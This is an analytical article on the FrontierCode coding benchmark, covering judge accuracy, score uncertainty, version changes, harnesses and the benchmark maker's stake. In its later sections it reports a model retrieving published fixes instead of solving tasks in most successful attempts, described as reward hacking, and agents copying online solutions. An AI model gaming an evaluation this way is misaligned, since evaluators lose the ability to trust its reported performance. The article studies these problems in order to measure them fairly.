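Most of Gemini's errors were bad patches it accepted. It accepted 22 of the 71 bad patches (31%) but rejected only 3 of the 44 good ones. Some of the 22 were hard cases, since the engineers had initially disagreed about 14 of them. On the 81 patches where the engineers had agreed from the start, kappa was 0.75.

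Gemini recognized 66% of the good patches with the draft rubrics and 93% with the corrected ones. The developers had changed 44 of the 50 drafts, most often to remove requirements that a correct fix didn't need. Cognition's authors look for the same fault by writing an alternative solution and checking whether it fails.

Shi and colleagues also found that the judge had cited compilation errors in five patches that had passed their tests. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* describes a similar weakness in a judge of code in which a model had combined two people's conflicting edits. In that 2026 study, the judge accepted no bad merges during calibration against human labels, but later accepted four of the five merges that failed an automatic check of the code's structure. Both cases support Cognition's preference for running a test or command wherever one can settle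 the question.

Tests can't determine whether code is readable, and the evidence on how well language models judge it is mixed. *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, compared a language model's reviews with those of several human annotators. The model and the annotators agreed 85% of the time (kappa 0.71) on whether a submission broke an explicit requirement. The model's scores for qualities such as readability also correlated strongly with human scores.

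*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, reports a much worse result from another dataset. Language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. An older statistical model that didn't use a language model did better on Java, at 0.31. Readability may be easier to compare between whole projects, which can differ greatly, than between short pieces of code.

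Judges can also be too generous about style. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three language models and 12 people assessed explanations of why a program had failed. They mostly agreed on concrete questions about the cause and what to do about it. But the models rated explanations as brief enough about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for the people. The people also disagreed among themselves about brevity, so the models had no clear human standard to match. The study covered explanations rather than patches, but judging brevity is similar to judging many aspects of code style.

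Irrelevant details can also sway a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a programming task. On tasks that involved writing tests, a GPT-based judge's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when the prompt included a distracting note about presentation. Such a note is unlikely to appear in FrontierCode's grading prompts, because the judge uses prompts from Cognition.

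The agent does control its own comments and variable names, though. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that longer variable names and comments vouching for the code made judges more likely to call it correct. Some of the judges in this research are old or small models, and a current model may be less affected by these cues. Cognition could check by removing the comments from a sample of patches and grading them again.

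### What a judge's mistakes would do to the scores

The effect of a grading mistake depends mainly on whether the criterion is a blocker. Cognition's published figures for Sonnet 5 imply that missed non-blockers lowered its Extended score by only 3.8 points, so correcting any wrong verdicts among them would add at most that much. A lenient judge that overlooked many style faults could inflate the score by more.

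A mistake about a blocker changes the result of the whole attempt. If a patch meets five blockers judged by a language model, and the judge recognizes each one 93% of the time, the patch has a 70% chance of passing (0.93⁵, assuming the mistakes are independent). At 98% per blocker, the chance is 90%. The 93% comes from Gemini's verdicts on whole patches, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for FrontierCode. Lu and colleagues don't say how many blockers depend on a language model.

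If the judge wrongly marks a failed blocker as passed, the mistake probably matters less for a patch with several faults, because the patch can pass only if the judge misses every failed blocker. A single mistake can be enough to let through a patch with one subtle fault.

Cognition could measure part of the problem by grading the original merged pull requests for tasks that still ask for the same change. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) did something similar with SWE-bench Verified and rubrics written by AI agents. With leading models, the human-written patches averaged above 0.8 out of 1 in each rubric category. If many merged pull requests failed FrontierCode's blockers, a maintainer could review each failure to decide whether the old code, the rubric or the judge caused it.

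## The June 2026 results and what 13.4% means

Claude Opus 4.8 came first on all three task sets when Cognition published FrontierCode on June 8, 2026. Lu and colleagues reported these scores in their text, with each model at its best reasoning effort:

| Model | Diamond | Main | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7% | – | – |
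| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

The scores partly reflect the harness each model ran in. In a launch-day discussion on Hacker News, swyx said that Cognition had run the models in their makers' own tools, such as Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for Opus 4.8.

### Claude Fable 5 takes the lead

Opus 4.8 held first place for one day. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and announced that it scored higher on FrontierCode than any other leading model, even at medium effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives scores and pass rates for three models, all at the xhigh effort setting.

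| Model | Diamond: score | Diamond: pass rate | Main: score | Main: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% | 30.2% | 46.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 34.3% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 25.5% | 28.2% |

Secondary sources have mixed up some of these numbers. The leaderboard site LLM Stats lists Fable 5's 46.3% score on Main beside a description of Diamond. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports 30.9% on Diamond at maximum effort. That figure comes from a chart of pass rates, so it is comparable to Opus 4.8's 14.5% pass rate, not its 13.4% score.

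Opus 4.8's scores at xhigh match those in Cognition's launch post, so xhigh was evidently its best setting on both Diamond and Main. This gives more support to the earlier estimate of about 55% on the middle 50 tasks, those in Main but not Diamond. The estimate of about 87% on the easiest 50 is less certain because a different setting may have been best on Extended.

On the middle 50 tasks, the same method gives estimates of 63.3% for Fable 5 and 45.3% for GPT-5.5. By these estimates, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by about 16 points on the hardest tasks and 8 on the middle ones, though Opus 4.8 had less room for improvement on the middle tasks. In both groups, Fable 5's lead equaled about 18% of the points that Opus 4.8 missed.

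Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its scores slightly. When the safeguards detect a request about a risky subject such as cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that this happened in 20.9% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but gives no figure for FrontierCode.

Cognition removed Fable 5 from its products on June 12, after a US government directive to suspend access, and restored it on July 1, according to its *Update on Claude Fable 5 in Devin* (2026). In the meantime, Devin's users still had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 had the higher FrontierCode score of the two, but on June 30 Cognition announced that Claude Sonnet 5 had beaten it.

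On launch day, swyx predicted that scores on Main would pass 80% in less than a year. Opus 4.8 is now several releases old. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a 49.1% score for that newer model on FrontierCode 2.0, which has different tasks and rubrics.

### Why 13.4% doesn't mean 86.6% rejected

Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, wrote that the maintainers behind FrontierCode would reject 86.6% of Opus 4.8's pull requests. That number is 100 minus the model's score of 13.4, which treats the score as a pass rate. Opus 4.8's pass rate on Diamond was 14.5%, about 36 of 250 attempts, and passing patches scored 92% on average (13.4 / 14.5).

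So 85.5% of the attempts failed at least one blocker, only 1.1 points from Hyrax's figure. The bigger mistake is applying either number to Opus 4.8's pull requests in general, because Diamond contains only the hardest third of the tasks. On Main, 62.7% of attempts failed. On Extended, at most 48.2% did, since the pass rate can't be lower than the score.

These figures don't measure how often AI-written code would be rejected in everyday programming, because the tasks aren't a random sample of the requests that developers make. A failed attempt also means only that the grading software predicted a maintainer would refuse the patch.

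### How much of the lead could be luck

Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 7.1 points on Diamond, a lead that four of the 50 tasks could account for. When a Hacker News commenter asked why the charts had no error bars, swyx replied that each task has 20 to 40 criteria and that reasonable confidence intervals would probably require 50 or more runs.

Extra criteria don't help much here, because one failed blocker reduces an attempt's score to zero. More runs would measure more precisely how well a model does on these 50 tasks, but not how well it would do on another 50 of the same kind, which matters more to anyone using the score to choose a model.

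It is possible to put an upper limit on that uncertainty from the published averages. A model's result on each task, averaged over five attempts, lies between 0 and 1. For a given overall average *p*, the results are most spread out if every task comes out at exactly 0 or 1. The standard error for *n* tasks is then the square root of *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*. For Opus 4.8 on Diamond:

√(0.134 × 0.866 / 50) ≈ 0.048

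The standard error is 4.8 percentage points, so two standard errors either side of 13.4% gives a range of about 4% to 23%. The uncertainty is probably smaller, because models often solve a task on some attempts and fail on others. If Opus 4.8 solved 13 of the tasks about half the time and never solved the rest, the standard error would be about 3.5 points.

The same formula gives a standard error of at most 3.4 points for GPT-5.5. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.8² + 3.4²), or about 5.9 points. The 7.1-point lead is only 1.2 times that standard error, and researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as reliable.

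But the errors aren't independent, because both models tried the same tasks. If Diamond happens to include a few tasks that are easy for any good model, both scores go up and the difference stays the same. Comparing the models task by task takes this into account.

Suppose Opus 4.8 solves seven tasks every time, GPT-5.5 solves three every time, and neither ever solves any others. Opus 4.8 leads by 8 points, and the formula for independent errors gives a standard error of 5.9. The task-by-task figure depends on which three tasks GPT-5.5 solves:

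| Tasks GPT-5.5 solves | Solved only by Opus 4.8 | Solved only by GPT-5.5 | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of Opus 4.8's seven | 4 | 0 | 3.8 points |
| Three different ones | 7 | 3 | 6.2 points |

Both cases produce the same two scores, but the first is much better evidence for Opus 4.8. Even so, it depends on four tasks. If two equally good models differed on four tasks, one of them would win all four by luck one time in eight. Lu and colleagues report averages and no task-by-task results, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

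The middle 50 tasks provide some independent support, since Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 on them by about 10 points with both models at xhigh. Opus 4.8 was probably better at this kind of work, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. Fable 5's 23.6-point lead over GPT-5.5 on Diamond is more than three standard errors, even by the cautious formula. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is about two standard errors. The order of the lower places at launch means little, because GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were within 2.5 points of each other.

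swyx checked internally and was satisfied that the bias from reporting each model's best effort level made no meaningful difference to the ranking. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this for the top two models at launch. With both at xhigh, Opus 4.8 led on Diamond by 7.7 points, slightly more than Cognition reported.

### Tokens, money and reviewers' time

Lu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 consistently used up to four times fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and they considered it the better trade-off between cost and performance. A Hacker News commenter read two points off Cognition's chart: 44.7% for GPT-5.5 at xhigh with 21,000 tokens, and 49.9% for Opus 4.8 at max with 75,000. These are evidently results on Extended, since 49.9% is well above anything Opus 4.8 scored on the harder sets.

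The difference in cost may be smaller. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* lists the price of Opus 4.8 as $25 per million output tokens, so writing 75,000 tokens would cost about $1.90, plus a charge for the text the model reads. It also reports that running Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of ten other benchmarks, cost $4,686 for Opus 4.8 at max and $3,357 for GPT-5.5 at xhigh. The difference is 40%, not 300%, though the tasks are different. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8.

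The commenter who read the chart argued that Opus 4.8 led mainly because it worked longer, and bet that GPT-5.5 would probably overtake it if it used as many tokens by going over the same tasks four times. This could be true on Diamond. GPT-5.5 passed 6.4% of its attempts there. If every task had the same chance, at least one of four attempts would pass on 23% of the tasks (1 − 0.936⁴), compared with the 14.5% Opus 4.8 passed with single attempts.

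However, 23% is the highest expected score for GPT-5.5 with four independent attempts at each task. The gain would be much smaller if it kept solving the same few tasks, and somebody would have to pick out the good patch from each group of four.

Token counts leave out the reviewer's time. At Diamond's pass rates, a reviewer would read about 7 of Opus 4.8's patches for each one that passed, compared with about 16 of GPT-5.5's. If Opus 4.8 used four times as many tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 would use about 43% fewer per passing patch. But a maintainer's time for reading nine more patches would normally cost far more than the tokens saved.

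### Higher effort, lower scores

Opus 4.8's scores didn't rise steadily with effort. On Extended, it scored 49.9% at max effort, below its best of 51.8%, so a lower setting must have done better. Another commenter noticed that it scored 8.2% at low effort and 5.9% at medium, apparently on Diamond. Chance could easily explain that drop, since two batches of 250 attempts with such low scores often differ by about 2 points.

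GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% to 6% on Diamond at every effort setting, according to Digital Applied's reading of Anthropic's chart. But Fable 5's pass rate rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max, so extra thinking does help at least one model on the hardest tasks.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a newer model, reported results on FrontierCode 1.1, a revised version whose scores aren't comparable with those from June. Opus 5 did best at medium effort, the second-lowest of its five settings, with 53.4% on Main and 63.6% on Extended. Its scores fell at the settings above "high".

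Anthropic's explanation is that at those settings, Opus 5 tends to refactor code or make other improvements the task doesn't require, and the grader penalizes changes outside the task's scope. When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within scope, performance recovered on most of the affected tasks. The published scores come from runs without that instruction.

Anthropic concludes that the decline is not primarily a limitation of the model. The experiment does show that Opus 5 can keep a patch small when asked, but a good contributor would leave unrelated improvements for a separate pull request without a reminder. Developers who use Opus 5 for small fixes can try medium effort first, or add a sentence about scope to the prompt.

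## How versions 1.1 and 2.0 changed the test and the scores

Cognition has revised FrontierCode twice since June. Version 1.1, which appeared by late July, prohibits looking up the solution online. Version 2.0, released on October 27, has 132 tasks, which require larger changes and have more blockers to meet.

For version 1.1, Epoch AI lists only two task sets, Main with 100 tasks and Extended with 150. It doesn't list Diamond, the set on which Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, so that score has no direct equivalent in version 1.1.

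### Internet use in version 1.1

An agent with internet access can read a library's documentation, as a human programmer would. It can also copy the answer if the task comes from a public pull request that the project has already merged.

Version 1.1 distinguishes legitimate internet use from what Epoch AI calls "consulting solution-bearing sources". A run flagged for unfair use scores zero, even if its patch meets every criterion.

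In the calendar task, an agent could fairly read the specification of the export format, but not the merged fix for the crash. Other cases are harder to classify. The project's forum might have an old comment in which the maintainer says exports should use `display_title`. A good human contributor would look for such a comment, but it reveals half the solution. The agent might also download the program's latest release for an innocent reason and find the fixed code in it. Epoch AI doesn't say what Cognition counts as a violation or how it detects one.

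Cognition could have avoided these questions by cutting off the internet, but then the agents would have had to work without documentation. Cursor, a competitor, argues that broad access can be appropriate when a test measures how well agents use a real codebase's context, but that it becomes a problem when it changes what the score means.

The benchmark Terminal-Bench has a similar rule. It gives zero to a trial in which the agent found the solution online, because the agent hasn't demonstrated the ability the task was meant to measure. It also requires a record of every passing trial, so that others can see how the agent got its answer.

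A zero may seem harsh when the grader could just leave the run out. Suppose an agent tries a task five times, solving it honestly once, copying a published fix twice and failing twice. There are three ways to score it:

| Treatment of the two copied runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Leave them out | 1 of 3, or 33% |
| Count them as zero | 1 of 5, or 20% |

If the runs were left out, an agent could raise its average by copying on tasks it can't solve, because honest attempts at those tasks would have counted as failures. Scoring the runs as zero removes that advantage, but it can understate a model's ability, since the agent might have solved the task without help. A mistaken flag also distorts the score as much as a mistaken verdict on a blocker.

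### Why the June models scored higher on version 1.1

Two models from the June results did far better on version 1.1:

| Model | Main in June | Main on version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 46.5% | +12.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% | 43.0% | +17.5 points |

GPT-5.5's June score comes from Anthropic's tests at one effort setting, and the model may have scored slightly higher at its best setting. Even so, Opus 4.8's lead fell from about 9 points to 3.5.

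Giving zeros to flagged runs can't have caused the rise, because it can only lower an average. Wider internet access might have helped if the June runs had been more restricted. There are at least three other possible causes:

- Cognition may have corrected blockers that were failing good patches, which would raise scores on Main in particular.
- It may have changed which 100 tasks count as the hardest. Opus 4.8 averaged 51.8% on all 150 tasks in June, so a less extreme selection could have produced 46.5% with no change to the grading.
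- It may have run the models again. If it had used the June runs to choose the hardest tasks, fresh runs would remove the bad luck built into those scores.

It is unclear which of these happened. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, which copies results from the data file behind Cognition's leaderboard, notes that the file labels the figures "new_score". The label suggests a recalculation but doesn't show what Cognition recalculated.

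Another clue is Claude Opus 5's performance on the 50 tasks that are only in Extended. In July, Anthropic reported that the model scored 53.4% on Main and 63.6% on Extended, which implies about 84% on those 50 tasks (3 × 63.6 − 2 × 53.4). The older Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the equivalent group in June. Cognition may have moved some harder tasks into that group or graded it more strictly, but a three-point difference on 50 tasks could easily be due to chance.

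Whatever the cause, the jump is large enough to distort any comparison across versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 of Main, 20.3 points above Opus 4.8's June score. The revision accounts for 12.2 of those points, so only the remaining 8.1, the gap between the two models on version 1.1, can count as progress.

### A crowded leaderboard

By October, version 1.1 no longer separated the leading models well. Seven of the models on LLM Reference's list scored between 50.0% and 54.6%. Grok 4.7 scored 47.6%, slightly below its predecessor, Grok 4.6, at 48.0%.

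Three of the four Anthropic models on the list, including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, scored best at medium effort. If the other two overreached at higher settings as Opus 5 did, the differences between models' scores on version 1.1 partly reflected how well they avoided overreaching.

The harnesses differ too. Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and Kimi K3 in a simpler program called mini-SWE-agent. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, instead ran every model in the same bare command-line harness for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A common harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, while the makers' own tools are closer to what customers use. The leaders are only a few points apart, so the choice of harness could change their order.

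### Larger tasks and stricter rubrics in version 2.0

Cognition describes most coding benchmarks as quick to saturate, meaning that the best models soon score so high that the test can't tell them apart. Version 2.0 makes the tasks harder in several ways at once:

| | Change from the earlier versions |
|---|---|
| Repositories | 55% more, or about 56 if the starting point was the original 36 |
| Blockers | 43% more |
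| Files changed in the reference solution | 67% more on average |
| Lines changed in the reference solution | 89% more on average |
| Size of the codebase | 25% larger |
| Reference solutions that differ from the code the project merged | 80%, up from 60% |

The number of changed lines grew by a factor of 1.89 and the number of changed files by a factor of 1.67, so the typical change to each file is only about 13% longer. Most of the extra work is in finding and editing more places, which Deng and colleagues found was hard for agents on SWE-Bench Pro.

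Version 2.0 allows larger patches and has stricter grading. An agent that fails may have lost track of a long change, or it may have finished it but missed one of the new blockers. The overall score doesn't show which happened.

The 132 tasks come from about 56 repositories, so each project supplies two or three on average, down from about four. Each project's habits therefore affect the score less. The test also covers more kinds of work, including security patches and performance optimizations.

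Useful tests for a speed improvement often pass on the old code too, so the rubric for performance tasks needs another check, such as a time limit.

A nearly complete security patch is rarely good enough, because an attacker needs only one remaining way in. Cognition says that exploits often depend on small details and that it audited the prompts, reference solutions and criteria more rigorously for this version. During one automated audit, an agent found a vulnerability in code that a project had already merged. Cognition's staff reviewed the finding and reported it to the maintainers.

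Audits like this help explain why four in five reference solutions now differ from the merged code. The differences make copying less useful, since an agent that finds the original pull request may copy its mistakes too. But they also make it harder to judge whether a maintainer would merge the patch. If the project's own fix would fail the new rubric, FrontierCode rejects code that the maintainer once merged. The stricter standard can still be reasonable, because that maintainer might well refuse the same patch after learning about the flaw. However, it suits a reviewer who has had 40 hours to think about one task, and ordinary reviewers have much less time.

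### What thoroughness means

Version 2.0 has a group of criteria that Cognition calls "thoroughness". They cover requirements for correct behaviour that the prompt doesn't state but that an agent can be expected to infer from the instructions and the existing code. They are meant to catch patches that superficially address the prompt but leave a serious fault.

One of Cognition's examples is a prompt that reports a bug in one code path (a route that the program can take through its code) when the same bug exists in a sibling path. In the calendar program, the two paths might be exporting an event and emailing an invitation to it:

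```python
def export_event(event):
    return "SUMMARY:" + event.title

def invitation_subject(event):
    return "Invitation: " + event.title
```

If the user never typed a title, `event.title` is `None`. Python can't join `None` to text, so both functions crash. The user has only tried exporting, and the bug report mentions only that.

An agent could fix the export by replacing `event.title` with `display_title(event)` in the first function. This would stop the reported crash and pass a hidden test of the export, but emailing an invitation to an untitled event would still cause the same crash. A thoroughness criterion could catch this by calling the second function with an untitled event. The agent could have found the problem by searching the code for `event.title`, which takes seconds.

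The search might also turn up a third function, which saves events to a server:

```python
def upload_event(event):
    return {"id": event.id, "title": event.title}
```

Here `None` is correct, because it records that the event has no title. If the agent used `display_title` here too, the server would store "(untitled)" as though the user had typed it. The agent therefore has to understand why the first two functions are wrong, because changing every similar line would fix those two bugs but create a new one.

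### When an unstated requirement is fair

The invitation test is fair by Cognition's definition because the crash has the same cause as the reported one, the evidence is in the repository, and nobody would want the program to crash. The pylint task that OpenAI criticized in SWE-bench lacked such evidence, because an agent could not have learned the function name that the tests needed from pylint's code.

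A requirement can also be partly fair. The agent can work out that sending an invitation shouldn't crash the program, but it may not be able to tell from the code what should happen instead. The program could send an invitation to "(untitled)", or it could ask the user for a title first. If nothing in the repository favors either option, a fair criterion would accept both. A test that required the exact subject line "Invitation: (untitled)" would check whether the agent had guessed the maintainer's preference.

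A reasonable objection, even to the clear cases, is that agents already change too much. The company behind Kiro, a coding tool, sells a workflow for bug fixes and reports that agents are nearly twice as likely as people to add defensive error handling. It says every bug fix aims to correct the faulty behaviour and preserve everything else. Many maintainers also prefer separate pull requests for separate problems, because small changes are easier to review and undo.

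That objection applies better to the calendar patch's forty reordered lines than to the invitation crash, which is the same bug in another place and can be fixed with one more call to an existing function. Whether bugs share a cause is a workable test for what belongs in the patch, but maintainers could still disagree. If forty functions had the same fault, some would want one fix for all of them and others would want to see it tried on one first.

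This is difficult for an agent because FrontierCode also penalizes patches that go too far. The inclination to look beyond the request, which lost Opus 5 points on version 1.1, would help it find the invitation crash. A human contributor who was unsure could fix the export and mention the other crash to the maintainer, who would probably be grateful, but an agent gets no credit for doing the same.

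### Why the gaps between models grew

Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions, each at its best reasoning effort. The figures for version 1.1 are for Main.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
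| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 points on version 1.1 to 27.8 on version 2.0. Cognition says version 2.0 separates tiers of models more clearly, and the scores support this. Treating the errors as independent, which is cautious, the gap was only about 1.5 standard errors on version 1.1, so even first and last place were hard to tell apart. On version 2.0 it is about 5. GPT-6 Astra's 14-point lead over Grok 4.7 is about 2.4 standard errors, so the break between the top two models and the rest is fairly reliable. The 2.7-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could be luck.

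A simple calculation suggests that the number of extra blockers isn't enough to explain the wider gaps. It assumes that a model meets each blocker with the same probability, independently of the others, and it treats the model's score as its pass rate. With 43% more blockers of the same difficulty, a pass rate of *p* on the old tasks would fall to *p*^1.43. Opus 5.5 would fall from 54.6% to 42%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 31%, so the gap between them would hardly change.

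In reality, Opus 5.5 did slightly better than that and Kimi K3 did far worse. If the old tasks had ten blockers each, their scores would correspond to these chances of meeting a single blocker:

| | Version 1.1, 10 blockers | Version 2.0, about 14 blockers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.2% | 88.6% |

These percentages are only an illustration, because real tasks differ in difficulty and a model's mistakes often occur together. They still suggest that the new blockers, or the larger tasks that come with them, are harder for Kimi K3 but not for Opus 5.5.

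Thoroughness could be part of the reason, because a weaker model may be more likely to stop at the reported bug. But the same models also separate on difficult tasks that leave little unstated. In September, Cognition published scores for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 on several other benchmarks, which can be set beside their FrontierCode results:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
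| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 68.5% | 5.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 44.2% | 9.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | 17.7% | 25.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 57.9% | 21.5% | 36.4 |

The largest gap is on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition uses a task from that benchmark as an example of a full specification. The agent must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists the features the agent can leave out, describes both hidden checks and states that the result must be at least 5,000 times faster, so the agent doesn't need to guess what a maintainer would want.

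Kimi K3 therefore falls far behind on some hard tasks even when the prompt is explicit. The wider gaps on FrontierCode 2.0 may come mostly from the size and difficulty of the work, with the unstated requirements adding an unknown amount. To find out, Cognition could run the same tasks twice, once with the current prompts and once with every thoroughness requirement written out. If Kimi K3 caught up in the second set of runs, its weakness would be in working out what the maintainer wanted rather than in doing the work.

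Version 1.1 may also have hidden existing differences between models. If most models could solve the same half of its tasks and almost none could solve the rest, their scores would bunch around 50% whatever their other abilities. Developers could also have favoured versions of their models that did well on 1.1, and models chosen this way would tend to fall further on new tasks. This concern applies especially to SWE-2, which Cognition itself trained.

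### The leaders on version 2.0

Opus 5.5 led the October results with 45.5%. Cognition also plotted each model's score against its average cost per attempt at list prices. Opus 5.5 was at the expensive end of the Pareto frontier, the group of models for which no rival is both cheaper and higher-scoring. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was at the low-cost end, and Cognition singled it out as especially strong for its price. Open-source models were furthest behind, with Western ones trailing Chinese ones such as Kimi K3.

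In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in its own comparison and apparently the highest published as of early December 2026. Opus 5.5 scored 3.6 points lower. With 132 tasks, the standard error of a single model's score can be as high as about 4.3 points, so Fable 5.2's lead is plausible but uncertain.

The scores of 49.1% and 45.5% can't be compared with the June or July figures to measure progress. Opus 5.5's score fell by 9.1 points in October because the test changed, not because the model became worse at programming. The 13.4% score from June covers only the hardest third of one set of tasks, while the 49.1% score from November covers all of another set. No fixed conversion between versions would work either, because the eight models' scores fell by different amounts, from 9 to 27 points.

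## Private tasks, outside checks and Cognition's own stake

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to limit contamination. It has released one full task, the jsonschema warning task, along with overall scores for many models and descriptions of its methods. It hasn't released the other tasks and their rubrics, or any task-by-task results, so outsiders usually can't check whether a blocker is fair. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro only because 731 of its tasks were public. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info" and copies Cognition's results without rerunning the test.

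The tasks are private, but testing a model through its maker's servers means sending that company the task description and parts of the code. In a July experiment, Anthropic told Opus 5 to stay within scope. Someone had to run the tasks with that modified prompt, so either Anthropic had the tasks or Cognition ran them for Anthropic.

Keeping a task private also can't hide a fix that the project has already published. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, describes using an agent to audit records of SWE-Bench Pro runs and reports that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts at max effort. The model's scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the projects' change histories and restricted internet access. FrontierCode's tasks also come from public projects, so it needs a check for copied answers as well as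 private rubrics.

### Cognition ranks its own models

Cognition sells Devin, trains its own coding models and ranks them against rivals on FrontierCode, for which it also supplied the tasks and the grader. It opened its September announcement of SWE-2 by reporting that the model scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within one point of Claude Fable 5.1, and was 64% cheaper.

Cognition cites its experience with Devin as a reason for building the benchmark. It says models struggle to infer users' intent and respect unstated constraints, so people have to step in. A company that sees many agents fail is well placed to write a realistic test, but that experience doesn't show that the test scores the company's own models fairly.

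Cognition's financial interest is more complicated than putting SWE-2 first, because Devin's customers can also choose models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cognition's published rankings put Opus 5.5 first on both versions 1.1 and 2.0. SWE-2 came sixth of eight on version 2.0, which makes a crude attempt to rig the results unlikely.

Cognition's training could also give SWE-2 a subtler advantage on FrontierCode. Cognition trains SWE-2 by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software called a verifier grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. For SWE-2, Cognition tripled the number of training environments and used earlier versions of the model to make the verifiers harder to exploit. Cognition writes both these verifiers and FrontierCode's graders. If both strictly limit patch size, SWE-2 could learn to write the small patches that FrontierCode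 rewards without ever seeing a FrontierCode task.

Cognition can also study its models' attempts alongside the private rubrics. It reported, for example, that SWE-2 at medium effort made its first real edit after a median of 18 steps on version 1.1, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7. Developers routinely study their models' attempts, but most rivals can't do so on these tasks.

### Did Cognition tune SWE-2 to the benchmark?

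SWE-2's score fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0. A drop like that can be a sign of tuning. But SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, an open-source model from another company, and Kimi K3's score fell just as far. The useful comparison is how much Cognition's training added on each test:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 points |
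| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 points |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 points |

SWE-2's advantage over Kimi K3 did not shrink on version 2.0. It should have shrunk if SWE-2 had memorized answers to version 1.1 or learned the quirks of its rubrics. The gains on the three benchmarks that other organizations built are also about as large. The simplest explanation is that the training made SWE-2 somewhat better at coding in general, and that version 2.0 is much harder for both models.

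The close match between 5.8 and 6.2 is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the cautious assumption that errors are independent, SWE-2's lead has a standard error of about 7 points on version 1.1 and 5 on version 2.0, so the standard error of the change in that lead could be as high as 8.6 points. It is probably much smaller because both models tried the same tasks, but even at half that size, a benefit of 4 or 5 points from tuning to version 1.1 could easily go unnoticed.

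The comparison also can't detect tuning that works equally well on both versions. Cognition built version 2.0 with largely the same methods, so a habit that raises scores on one version would probably raise them on the other. That would be a problem only if maintainers didn't like the habit.

The harness is another possible reason for the gain. Kimi K3 ran in mini-SWE-agent on version 1.1, while SWE-2 probably ran in Devin, Cognition's only harness among the four Epoch AI lists. Running both models in both harnesses would show how much of the gain comes from SWE-2 itself.

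### How much the harness matters

Cognition's leaderboard compares combinations of a model and a harness, because the models don't all run in the same one.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether models do better in their makers' own harnesses. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted the same 80 private tasks twice, once in its maker's harness and once in a neutral one called deepagents.

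| Model | Maker's harness | Neutral harness | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points (−10.0 to +7.5) |
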